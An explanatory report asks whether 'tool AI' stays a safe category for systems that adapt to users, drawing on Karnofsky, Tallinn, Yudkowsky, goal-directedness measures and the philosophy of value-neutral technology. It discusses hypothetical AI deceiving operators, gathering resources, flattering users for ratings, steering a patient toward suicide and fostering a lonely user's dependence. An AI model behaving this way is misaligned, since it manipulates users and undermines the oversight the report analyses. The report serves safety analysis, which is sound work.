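# Whether tool AI is a coherent safety category for systems that adapt to users

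## What people mean by tool AI, and why it was proposed as a safe kind

Tool AI is artificial intelligence meant for people to use for their own purposes, without pursuing goals of its own. People usually contrast it with an agent, a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early debate. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Most writers who feared such a machine pictured an agent. An agent that picks actions because they raise some quantity can end up deceiving its operators, or gathering resources nobody meant it to have, because those actions also raise the quantity. Karnofsky argued that a useful AGI need not be an agent.

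The software Karnofsky described carried out the requests people typed. Many current systems also infer what their users feel and want, remember it, and change in response. People usually mean several things at once by "tool", and whether the word still describes a safe kind of AI when a system adapts in this way depends on those meanings.

### The Google Maps example

Karnofsky worked out the idea in 2011, in a phone call and then six weeks of email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. They were arguing about the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, with goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought the institute had skipped a simpler option, an AI modeled on Google Maps (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

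A user types a destination into a navigation program, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and draws the best one on a map. A user who dislikes the route can ask for a different road or destination, and the program calculates again. The program does nothing more after showing the route, and the user does the driving unless someone connects the program to the car.

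A general version would do the same with a far better predictor. Karnofsky wrote it out for Tallinn as a few lines of code. The program takes the user's request and builds from it a scoring function $U$, which measures how well any outcome fits what the user asked for. It has a fixed body of data $D$ and a fixed list $A$ of possible actions. For each action $a$ it predicts the outcome $f(a, D)$, scores that outcome, and keeps the best:

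$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a, D))$$

The last line of the program reports $a^*$ to the user, with an interface for exploring its likely consequences. An agent could run the same calculation, but the last line of its program would execute $a^*$ instead of reporting it.

Karnofsky made the case for tool AI publicly in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the relevant part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky argued that a program that ranks options and reports them does not act to increase any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. It may misinterpret the question and rank a bad option first, but that is an ordinary error, and the user has a chance to catch it because the options and scores are displayed before anything happens. Karnofsky also thought that calculating and executing could easily be separated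 in nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky concluded that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of AGI, and that the institute needed to explain why an AGI would have to act.

Karnofsky anticipated two complications. If the program needs more data, he argued, it can recommend collecting them and explain why. If its owners want a better tool, they can run it through a set number of rounds of self-improvement.

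In the emails, Karnofsky still called the machine "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve a user's aims whether they were good or bad. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program itself. The safety claim therefore covers only deception by the system and actions that nobody authorised, and does not extend to misuse.

Tallinn granted that such a system was possible but doubted that it would stay a tool. A trivial "master" program could query the predictor in a loop and carry out its answers. In his example, the program keeps asking which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Rival groups would also be under pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for humans. The prediction function also seemed to Tallinn to hide all the real problems. He thought there was less than a 10 percent chance,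 and probably less than 1 percent, that the first AGI would be of this type, have no side effects, and never help anyone build an AGI of another type. Karnofsky's main reply was that people would not set the system up to act until they were very confident it was safe, but this is a guess about people that nothing in the design enforces.

In a smaller exchange that has since become more important, Tallinn asked whether the system could predict individual human beings. Karnofsky thought precise prediction might be impossible, just as people cannot predict a given insect very precisely despite being much smarter than it. Yet the first line of the code for Karnofsky's tool already calls for "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". That function is trivial in a route planner, where the user types an address, but a general assistant like Karnofsky's tool needs a user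 model, meaning the information a system infers or stores about a user's traits, emotions, beliefs and desires. Tallinn did list "manipulative answers" among the possible side effects, but neither of them asked what happens to the safety argument when the user model gets very good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, disputed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that tools escape the difficulties of agents, and within a few years Karnofsky had also moved away from the argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the tool-agent distinction had once seemed a strong candidate for why experts ignored the institute. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what its behaviour achieves, may make an effective agent easier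 to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results, and Karnofsky had been counting on that kind of transparency. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. He had changed his mind partly because he had seen no machine-learning researchers use the argument, though that is fairly weak evidence about whether the argument is any good.

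Companies now deploy agents widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars were scaling up agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.3 percent of organisational users of OpenAI's products had used its agent Codex in the previous four weeks, though under 1 percent of individual users had. When Karnofsky proposed tool AI, he could claim to be describing how nearly all software already worked, but anyone who proposes it in late 2026 is proposing to depart from common practice.

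People still propose tool AI, or ideas close to it. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) treats general intelligence as a collection of AI services. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps a non-agentic predictor separate from the ordinary program code that determines when to query it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

*Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes the four types of AI that the philosopher compared. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly for very long-range objectives. A tool is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way at all. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ mainly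 in how people would keep control of them. He also warned that it is less obvious than it looks which types are safer.

An oracle and a tool can look the same to a user, who asks either one a question and gets an answer. Karnofsky nevertheless insisted that they differ. In the institute's discussions, an oracle was an agent that was either confined to a box or had the goal of answering questions helpfully, while a tool had no goal that required confinement. Even if both gave the same answer, only the oracle would have an interest in what the user did next. Bostrom used the word "oracle" for both kinds of system.

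Grace suggested that the types vary along two axes: goal-directedness and oversight, or how much ongoing say humans have in what the system does. People tend to assume that tools have plenty of oversight because they picture somebody using them. But Grace also described "autonomous tools", such as an AI that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books, without supervision or any particular outcome as its goal. A boxed oracle is the reverse case, with goals but no freedom to act on them.

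Grace also doubted how much oversight helps. If a genie previews its plan before acting, the preview is useful when the system already has some indication of which features its user might dislike. If the system is wrong about the user's values and has no sign of the error, its summary will probably leave out the details that matter. Grace was writing about genies, but the same objection applies to the reporting step in Karnofsky's program, since any short report on a large plan has to omit details.

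### Three conditions in one word

Calling an AI system a tool can involve three separate claims. The goal condition is that the system has no goals of its own. The action condition is that it affects the world only through what its user decides to do. The ends condition is that it serves ends the user has independently of it. Karnofsky argued for the goal and action conditions at length. He had little reason to argue for the ends condition, because his example fully met it.

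Suppose a driver uses a map app to get to her sister's house. The app meets the goal condition because she can ignore the recommended route, and nothing in the app is designed to stop her or change her mind. It meets the action condition because it cannot steer the car. She also wanted to see her sister before she opened the app, and would have wanted to without it, so the app supplied a means to an end she already had.

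These conditions can fail one at a time. A coding agent that edits files and runs commands fails the action condition even when the user chose the end and would stand by it. The boxed oracle fails the goal condition. A system that failed only the ends condition would have no goals and take no actions, yet its users would come away wanting things they would not have wanted without it. Karnofsky's argument does not show that such a system is safe, because it relies on a human to review the recommendation, and that review is worth much less if the system has helped form the wishes the human uses to judge it.

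Google Maps has since become less like the example. In March 2026, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) introduced Ask Maps, a conversational feature that takes requests such as a cosy place with a table for four at seven. It offers vegan options to users whose searches and saved places suggest they prefer them. By August, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) had announced "agentic capabilities". Ask Maps can find open restaurants along the way home and put a dish in the user's cart for the user to review and order. It remembers past conversations if the user keeps history on, and it can draw on Gmail if the user connects it.

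A person still completes the order, so the action condition mostly holds, though less clearly than in 2012. Whether the ends condition holds depends largely on what decides the ranking. TechSpot reported that paid listings do not currently affect the suggestions, and that Google's managers declined to discuss how the feature might make money in the future. If paid listings did start to affect the suggestions, they might look much the same to the user.

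### From route planner to companion

Real products change quickly and their makers publish little about how they train them, so an invented product, the planner, is a more convenient example. In its first version, a user types an address and gets a route, as with the old map.

In the second version, the same user, who has recently moved to the city, asks what to do on a Friday evening. The planner proposes a film, a restaurant nearby and a way home. The user had only a vague idea of what they wanted, and the planner supplied most of the specifics.

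The third version of the planner draws on several months of the user's history. The user makes bookings for one person, writes longer messages late at night, and no longer asks for directions to friends' houses. The planner infers that the user is lonely. It starts asking how the user's day went, and on some Fridays the user stays home and talks to it.

The planner still meets the action condition, because it only produces text and the user decides what to do. The ends condition is much harder to judge. The user may have wanted company from the start and found it, or may have wanted friends and now want the planner instead. The second case would be a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by interacting with a system. The conversations alone don't show whether the planner meets the goal condition. That depends on how the company built the third version, particularly how it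 made the planner adapt.

Adaptation to users means any change in a system's behaviour in response to a user. That covers at least four different processes:

1. Reading the user within a conversation. The user mentions a long week, and the planner suggests somewhere quiet. When the conversation ends, nothing carries over.
2. Memory across conversations. The planner stores the fact that this user eats alone on Fridays and consults it next time. The underlying model is the same as before and simply has more to read.
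3. Training on one user's reactions. The planner adjusts its parameters, or the rule by which it ranks suggestions, according to what this user accepted and what they ignored. After a few months the user has, in effect, a program of their own.
4. Training or choosing versions on many users' reactions. The company retrains the planner on millions of responses, or releases two versions and keeps the one that people come back to more often. Someone who opens it for the first time meets a planner that strangers' reactions have already shaped.

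Daniel's two announcements describe reading and memory. Neither mentions training on users' reactions.

These kinds of adaptation should be treated separately because they change different parts of Karnofsky's formula. Reading the user changes the request from which the program builds $U$. Memory adds the user's responses to earlier suggestions to $D$, which was fixed in the original formula, but the calculation stays the same and still ends in a report. Training on reactions changes the calculation itself, based on how earlier outputs affected people. This means changing how the program builds $U$, how it predicts, or how it words the report.

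The claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone assumed that its outputs did not serve to raise any quantity. The number of users who come back next week is such a quantity when a company uses it to choose between versions of the planner. An engineer could read every line of the planner's code without finding that number, because it is used only in the company's release process. This selection may give the planner a goal, or only make it behave as though it had one. Either way, the fact that the program ends by reporting is no longer enough to show that it has no reason to trick anyone.

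### Tests for a safety category

The claim that tool AI is a safe kind of system is stronger than the claim that some tools are safe. The writers discussed so far give no standard for judging whether a category of AI is safe, so the three tests used here are this report's own.

1. One can recognise its members. An engineer, auditor or regulator needs to be able to sort members from non-members on evidence that they can actually get. "AI that will never hurt anyone" would be a fine category if anybody could tell what was in it.
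2. Membership lowers a stated risk. "AI written in Python" is easy to recognise and no safer for it. The risk has to be stated because a category can help with one danger and do nothing about another, as Karnofsky's tool helps with deception and not with misuse.
3. Membership survives use. What counts as a tool on the day of release should still count as one after a year of real users, updates and connections to other software. "AI that nobody has connected to the internet" is recognisable and probably does lower some risks, until somebody plugs in a cable.

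Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it in 2012, does well on all of these tests. A programmer can find the line of code that reports the route and check that no line executes it. The program has no goal that the driver's choice could advance, so deliberate deception is not a serious worry, and it remains unchanged after a thousand journeys. Each of the objections that Karnofsky met or later conceded concerns a different test. The opacity of deep learning makes tool AIs harder to recognise, since a trained network has no separate line for an auditor to check. Tallinn's master program is a problem for the survival test, because a few lines of someone else's code turn the tool into part of an agent.

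Adaptation also threatens survival, and it is harder to notice because nobody has to attach anything to the planner. The planner could meet all three conditions at release and stop meeting the ends condition after some months of ordinary use, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

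## How to tell a tool from an agent

Karnofsky described his tool in a few lines of code, and Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* is largely an attempt to work out what those lines would have to compute. The program must understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan, and explain it. Karnofsky named these four components but didn't say how any of them works. An agent needs nearly all of them too, so Yudkowsky concluded that building a tool would require much the same skills as building an agent and involve many of the same dangers.

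### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's code checks every possible action, which real route planners can't do even for roads. They try promising routes first, and the faster methods return a route close to the best, so the answer depends partly on how the program searches. On open-ended problems, the search is much of the difficulty. It took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. Yudkowsky thought that a planner able to beat people at problems like this would, unlike a route planner, have to do original research and write its own code.

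Explaining the plan is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A natural fix is to make the program prefer plans the user can understand, but it then has to search over possible explanations, predict what each would lead the user to believe, and choose one on that basis.

Yudkowsky took an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that if it tells the patient they will die soon whatever happens, they will choose suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. It therefore gives that reply. The reply may be accurate, so rewarding accurate beliefs doesn't prevent it. Rewarding good outcomes instead would favour falsehoods that steer people towards whatever the program scores as good. Yudkowsky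 did not think that any particular failure was certain.

All these failures require a program that chooses its words by predicting how the listener will react, which Karnofsky's program doesn't do. It searches over actions, and a fixed display shows the best one. A designer can keep it that way by accepting that users won't understand some recommendations. Yudkowsky also allowed that a tool might be the best design, and that requiring plans to pass through a human may have some benefit, though he had made little progress in identifying it. Developers did build general-purpose software that mostly answers questions. Chai and Railton note in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), a University of Michigan working paper, that early versions of ChatGPT could summarise documents and write poems but only reacted to prompts.

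Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against the tools people most want, which explain their advice well and adapt it to the user. The planner that talks to a lonely user on Friday evenings is one such tool.

Neither man offered a way to examine a finished system and tell whether it was a tool or an agent. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, but denied that Google Maps seeks to maximise one. Anyone who uses that distinction has to explain what it means for a system to seek to maximise a utility function, beyond behaving in a way that fits one.

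### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may credit a system with goals when doing so helps them predict it. He called this the intentional stance. People can also predict a system from its physical parts or from what its makers designed it to do. The design is enough to predict a thermostat, and talk of what it "wants" adds very little. But assuming that a strong chess program is trying to win may be the only practical way to guess its next move.

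But almost any system fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can credit a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Dennett's proposal therefore needs some measure of how much assuming the goal improves the prediction.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supplied one. They imagine a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. An observer who knows nothing about mice predicts each move with a coin flip, and the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual move is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but imperfectly, can do better, averaging −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the improvement, 0.19. In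 symbols, for a single choice among $n$ options,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual behaviour, $S$ is what it sees and $D$ is what it does. The alternatives $\pi'$ are the behaviours expected of something that pursues the goal $U$ with varying competence and is otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

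The score measures how strongly a system's behavior suggests that it is pursuing a target, so hitting an easy target adds less to it. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small simulated grid from one square to three, the score of a system that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Similarly, if a user gives everything five stars, an assistant's success in pleasing that user is little evidence of what goal it is pursuing.

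The method also works when nobody knows the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. An investigator can then take the highest score over a class of possible goals, but still has to choose what to measure. If no one records whether users still see their friends, a planner that steers them away from their friends may get a misleadingly low score. The method also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, which here would mean trying other planners on lonely people or on a very good simulation of them.

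### Two systems that flatter

Suppose two assistants each classify incoming messages by whether the user's mood is low or cheerful. Both flatter users in a low mood and answer cheerful users plainly, and each group rates that kind of reply more highly. A programmer wrote this rule into system A because it seemed polite. System B learned the same rule in training, where a company rewarded replies that users rated well. Because A and B behave identically, they get the same goal-directedness score with respect to ratings, which is the maximum, 0.69.

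Then users tire of flattery and start rating it lower. The company retrains B, and B stops flattering. A keeps flattering because nothing connects its rule to the ratings.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock is not an agent, even if it is exactly the right size to block a pipe, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

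*Discovering Agents* turns the definition into an experiment with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has only a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30 percent. If the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials, it starts choosing left. It also starts choosing left if they leave the cheese alone but alter the ice so that it usually slides the wrong way, because choosing left then usually takes it to the right, where the cheese usually is.

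The results go into a diagram with two layers. The lower layer holds what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, the square it lands on and whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer holds the rule behind each of these, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse chooses. The experimenters change one rule at a time, hold the rest fixed, and draw an arrow from it to any rule that changes in response. The mouse's rule changes when the rule for the ice or the cheese does. It stops changing if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands, which confirms that the mouse was adapting because of the consequences. If the landing square no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that the landing square was only a means to getting the cheese.

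The same experiments would work on B together with its retraining. If the company replaced the ratings with random numbers, B's rule would no longer follow changes in what users like. B would also stop learning what lifts people's moods if the ratings stayed real but moods no longer affected them. So the ratings are the goal, and the user's mood is a means to it. Nobody could tell this from B's friendly replies.

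Kenton and colleagues used the method to question an earlier proposal for safer recommender systems. A recommender rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks. The diagrams then in use showed that this gave the system no incentive to change anybody's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such user models to past clicks, which already reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people became easier to sway, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system could therefore still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though it was never rewarded for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues add that the proposal was probably meant for a user model built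 in another way.

The causal test has weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' proof that it finds the right diagram relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. MacDermott and colleagues (two of whom had worked on the causal test) object that it gives a yes-or-no answer even though agency comes in degrees, and that the answer depends on which variables the modeller labels as rules. Their own measure is easier to compute, but it describes behaviour only in the situations observed, so it cannot distinguish A from B. They suggest that applying it to altered situations might fix this.

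The test also arguably classifies Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, as an agent with respect to travel time, because it recommends another route when a road closes and the map data change. But if drivers began to ignore routes with left turns, a program like the one Karnofsky described would go on recommending them, because it adapts to changes in the roads but not to the effect of its advice on drivers. The test is therefore informative about safety only when the tester specifies which outcome is at stake, and for systems that adapt to users, the important outcomes are the users' reactions.

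### The four kinds of adaptation

A only reads the user within a conversation. It responds to the user's mood, and would respond the same way if its replies stopped having any effect. Reading alone doesn't make a system an agent, but a language model can also adapt to consequences through what it reads. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to inform a human about changed consequences, since one can simply tell them, and one can tell a language model too. Suppose the planner reads that flattery now bores the user and switches to gossip, which keeps the user talking just as well. It has adapted to consequences without retraining. If it stops flattering only because the user asked it to, it has followed an instruction. One transcript may not show which happened, so a tester would have to vary what flattery achieves while keeping the user's instructions the same.

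Whether memory makes the planner an agent depends on what it stores. Facts about the user's habits don't make it one. But a record of which messages kept the user talking can have the same effect as retraining, if the planner looks up the messages that worked and sends more like them. Its behaviour would then adapt to any change in what works, even though its parameters stay fixed.

When a program is trained on one user's reactions, the program and its updating together pass the causal test directly. They form a small agent whose goal is whatever the updating rewards, such as getting the user to accept its suggestions. As long as the updating continues, the program may change within days of an inspection.

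When a company trains a program on many users' reactions, the copy on any one person's phone can be as fixed as A. The company adapts the program between versions. A company that releases two versions and keeps the more popular one gets the same result, even if it never trains on reactions.

Kenton and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning in general. The trained policy is usually not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. They also count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater cooled the room. By this reasoning A and its programmer also form an agent, as does nearly every artefact with its maker, so the reasoning doesn't seem to separate tools from agents. But A's rule changes only if a person decides to change it, and that person can say why,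 whereas B can come to flatter without anyone at the company deciding that it should or knowing that it does.

### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues conclude from cases like these that agency depends on a frame of reference. To call something an agent, an observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. They consider each choice arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

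For safety, the choice is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues make it sound, because the risk in question narrows it. Someone who worries that tonight's planner will manipulate a user during one conversation should test the model and its memory. If the worry is that next year's planner will have learned to keep people at home, the test has to include the retraining, the ratings and the rule by which the company picks versions. Each choice can be right for the system it covers. But an auditor who receives only the model's parameters can't settle the second worry, however good their instruments are.

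*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system. Most such models contain one agent in an environment that doesn't adapt to it. If two mice in the maze each watch the other and try to decide whether it is bluffing, the calculation becomes unmanageable. A planner and its user are in a similar position. The planner learns what keeps the user talking, while the user learns what gets a good response from the planner and may come to want different things. No measure described so far works well when the user's goals are changing too.

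### Agency in degrees

Chai and Railton compare systems on seven capacities instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. A system can have each of these to a different extent: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to actions, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum learns a map of the room and starts when the floor is dusty. Both have these capacities only to a small extent, but they still differ from a grain of sand that a current carries along the larva's path.

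The profile separates properties that "tool" and "agent" lump together. Chai and Railton describe assistants in smart glasses that watch a person work, give instructions and adjust them to what the person does. Such a system acts on the world only through a human, so it can meet the action condition and still be an agent. B with its retraining has an uneven profile, since it learns from feedback but need not plan anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that an agent be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. B might fail that standard, because rewards can make flattery more common without anything in B representing why it works, but B would still flatter lonely people.

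Experiments have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities on a task someone gives it. They asked models to build tall towers from blocks the models had to measure, and tested the measuring separately. If random stacking gives 15 centimetres and a model's skills would allow 18, a model that reaches 16.5 scores 0.5, halfway between random stacking and full use of its abilities. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full use, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger job. Those models are now old. More importantly, the score concerns goals that a user supplies. A good tool would also score well, so a high score doesn't show that a system has goals of its own.

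Looking inside a model may help to tell whether it is a tool or an agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open language model steer through small mazes and trained probes, which are simple programs that read information off the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, even where they weren't the best moves in the real maze. Its behaviour alone could mislead. In one set of mazes that had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and someone who watched only those runs might conclude that collecting keys was its goal. Probing is promising for auditors, but a goal such as keeping a user company is much harder to look for than a square in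 a maze.

### Whether only people can be agents

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that machines have no agency to measure. Margaryan was responding to the writer Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent rather than a tool. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently can't do. By this definition, AI is a tool however well it adapts, and the purposes belong to the people who use it.

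Even if this is right and B intends nothing, retraining will make B flatter users if ratings reward flattery, including users whom flattery harms. Neither the causal test nor the risk it identifies depends on intentions. A long deception does require planning, but experiments can test whether a system plans, and Arghal and colleagues found short plans inside a fairly small model. A definition of agency based on human beings can't rule out longer plans.

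The argument is stronger when the question is who should answer for the harm, because somebody chose to train B on ratings. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, closely tied to accountability, and not a quantity inside a machine. They warn that companies benefit from talk of AI agents because it can shift blame from developers to the model. The causal test is compatible with that warning. In B's case, the agent is the model together with its retraining, and the company runs that retraining, so it can hardly claim that the agent was separate from it.

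Margaryan warns that tools can also be harmful, because people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, which would damage their autonomy, privacy and relationships. Even if every AI system is a tool in Margaryan's sense, some may still fail the ends condition.

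## Whether a tool can be neutral about what it is used for

People who call AI "just a tool" often mean that only the ways people use it are good or bad. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts themselves contain no values. In an example from Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, one person uses a knife to commit murder and another uses the same knife to peel an orange for someone who is starving. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry making the same point about GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

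If the thesis were true of AI systems, the ends condition would look easy to meet, because a system with no values would have none to substitute for the user's.

### Pitt's argument

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis. Joseph Pitt defended it in a 2014 chapter titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs the argument as two premises:

1. An artefact contains values, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
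2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.

It follows that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second premise by imagining the blueprint of an overpass. One number gives the bridge's height and another the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page marks either as somebody's value. He finds no values in the finished bridge either. It is made of brick and stone, and he asks of the values supposedly in it, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also asks whose values they would be, using the football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech, as an example. The president sees it as a source of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as everything good about the university.

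The trivial sense arises because every decision involves weighing risks. An engineer offered a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and the ceiling will reflect that decision. But the results of all other decisions reflect such judgments too, so Pitt thinks we learn nothing about technology in particular from this.

Miller rejects the first premise, arguing that values in artefacts often work because nobody notices them. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but most passers-by just see a bench. Heyndels answers that a value can be hard to notice but still identifiable. A counterexample would be a value that not even an expert could identify, and Miller doesn't offer one. Heyndels's answer seems right, and anyone who wants to audit AI systems has a reason to accept the premise anyway, because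 they can't do anything about a value that no one could find. The argument then depends on the second premise.

### Low bridges and sea dikes

The best-known example against Pitt is a set of bridges on Long Island. In 1980 Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had built the parkway overpasses too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. If Winner was right, the height on the blueprint reflects that aim.

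Winner took the evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges later disputed it, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Miller treats the story as true for the sake of argument, and Heyndels thinks the case against Pitt survives even if the story is false. Pitt claimed that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a possible bridge built for the reason Winner gave is enough to refute him. The dispute is also empirical. Historians try to establish what the bridges were for by checking sources and looking for other explanations, which would make little sense if it were impossible to find out.

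Pitt also imagined manufacturers responding to the bridges by selling lower buses, in which case Moses would have failed to keep anyone from the beach. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes distinguish the value a designer intends, the value the artefact embodies, and the value people realise when they use it. They hold that an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and its properties can contribute to it in suitable conditions. By this definition, the bridges would still embody Moses's value with lower buses on the road, but would no longer realise it.

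Their example is the sea dike, whose function is to protect people from flooding. That protection is a kind of safety, so it is hard to describe what a dike does without mentioning a value. The function of a kitchen knife is to cut. Cutting may serve health, pleasure or murder, but none of these is part of what makes something a knife. The knife could therefore be neutral, but the dike isn't, which is enough to refute the thesis that all artefacts are neutral.

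Miller proposes a principle that relies less on knowing the designer's intentions. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if performing that function well requires certain physical features, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. Miller takes an example from Eric Katz. The furnaces in Nazi death camps had extra chambers to speed up the burning, and they mixed the ashes of different people. Ordinary crematoria avoid mixing ashes because families want to bury their dead, so nothing except mass murder explains the furnaces' design.

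The third condition is hard to meet. If low overpasses had also been much cheaper to build, the principle couldn't be used to show that Moses's bridges embody a value. They might still embody one, because Miller offers the principle as only one way of showing that an artefact does.

### What an artefact is for

Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong, but disagrees with Miller's reasons. Miller points out that people can identify values from design documents and warning signs. Pitt could reply that the values are in the words, not in the metal they are printed on.

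Heyndels argues that Pitt wrongly treats a bridge as only a physical object. A physicist can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but calling the hammer broken depends on knowing what hammers are for. A description of an artefact therefore has to include its function, and people routinely identify functions empirically, as biologists do for hearts and historians do for bridges. If a bridge's function is to keep certain people off a beach, anyone who identifies that function has also identified the value.

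A tool can have a function that nobody intended. Heyndels gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's sense of identity. Perhaps nobody carved it for that reason and nobody in the group has noticed the effect, but it helps explain why the group keeps the pole. By the same reasoning, if people keep returning to one version of an app because it discourages them from going out, and the company keeps that version because it is popular, then discouraging people from going out is one of the app's functions.

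It is less clear that an unintended function puts a value in the artefact. In 2009 users found that an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that such a product goes against the value of fairness whatever its makers intended. Pitt could accept that the camera had unfair effects and still deny that it contained any value. The case against Pitt is stronger when someone chose the function and the artefact reliably performs it.

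### Changing what is easy to do

The philosopher David Morrow argues that technology is not neutral, without claiming that technologies contain values. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out his argument. Morrow takes neutrality to mean that a technology has bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. He then describes technologies that do harm when ordinary, decent people use them, by making some options easier.

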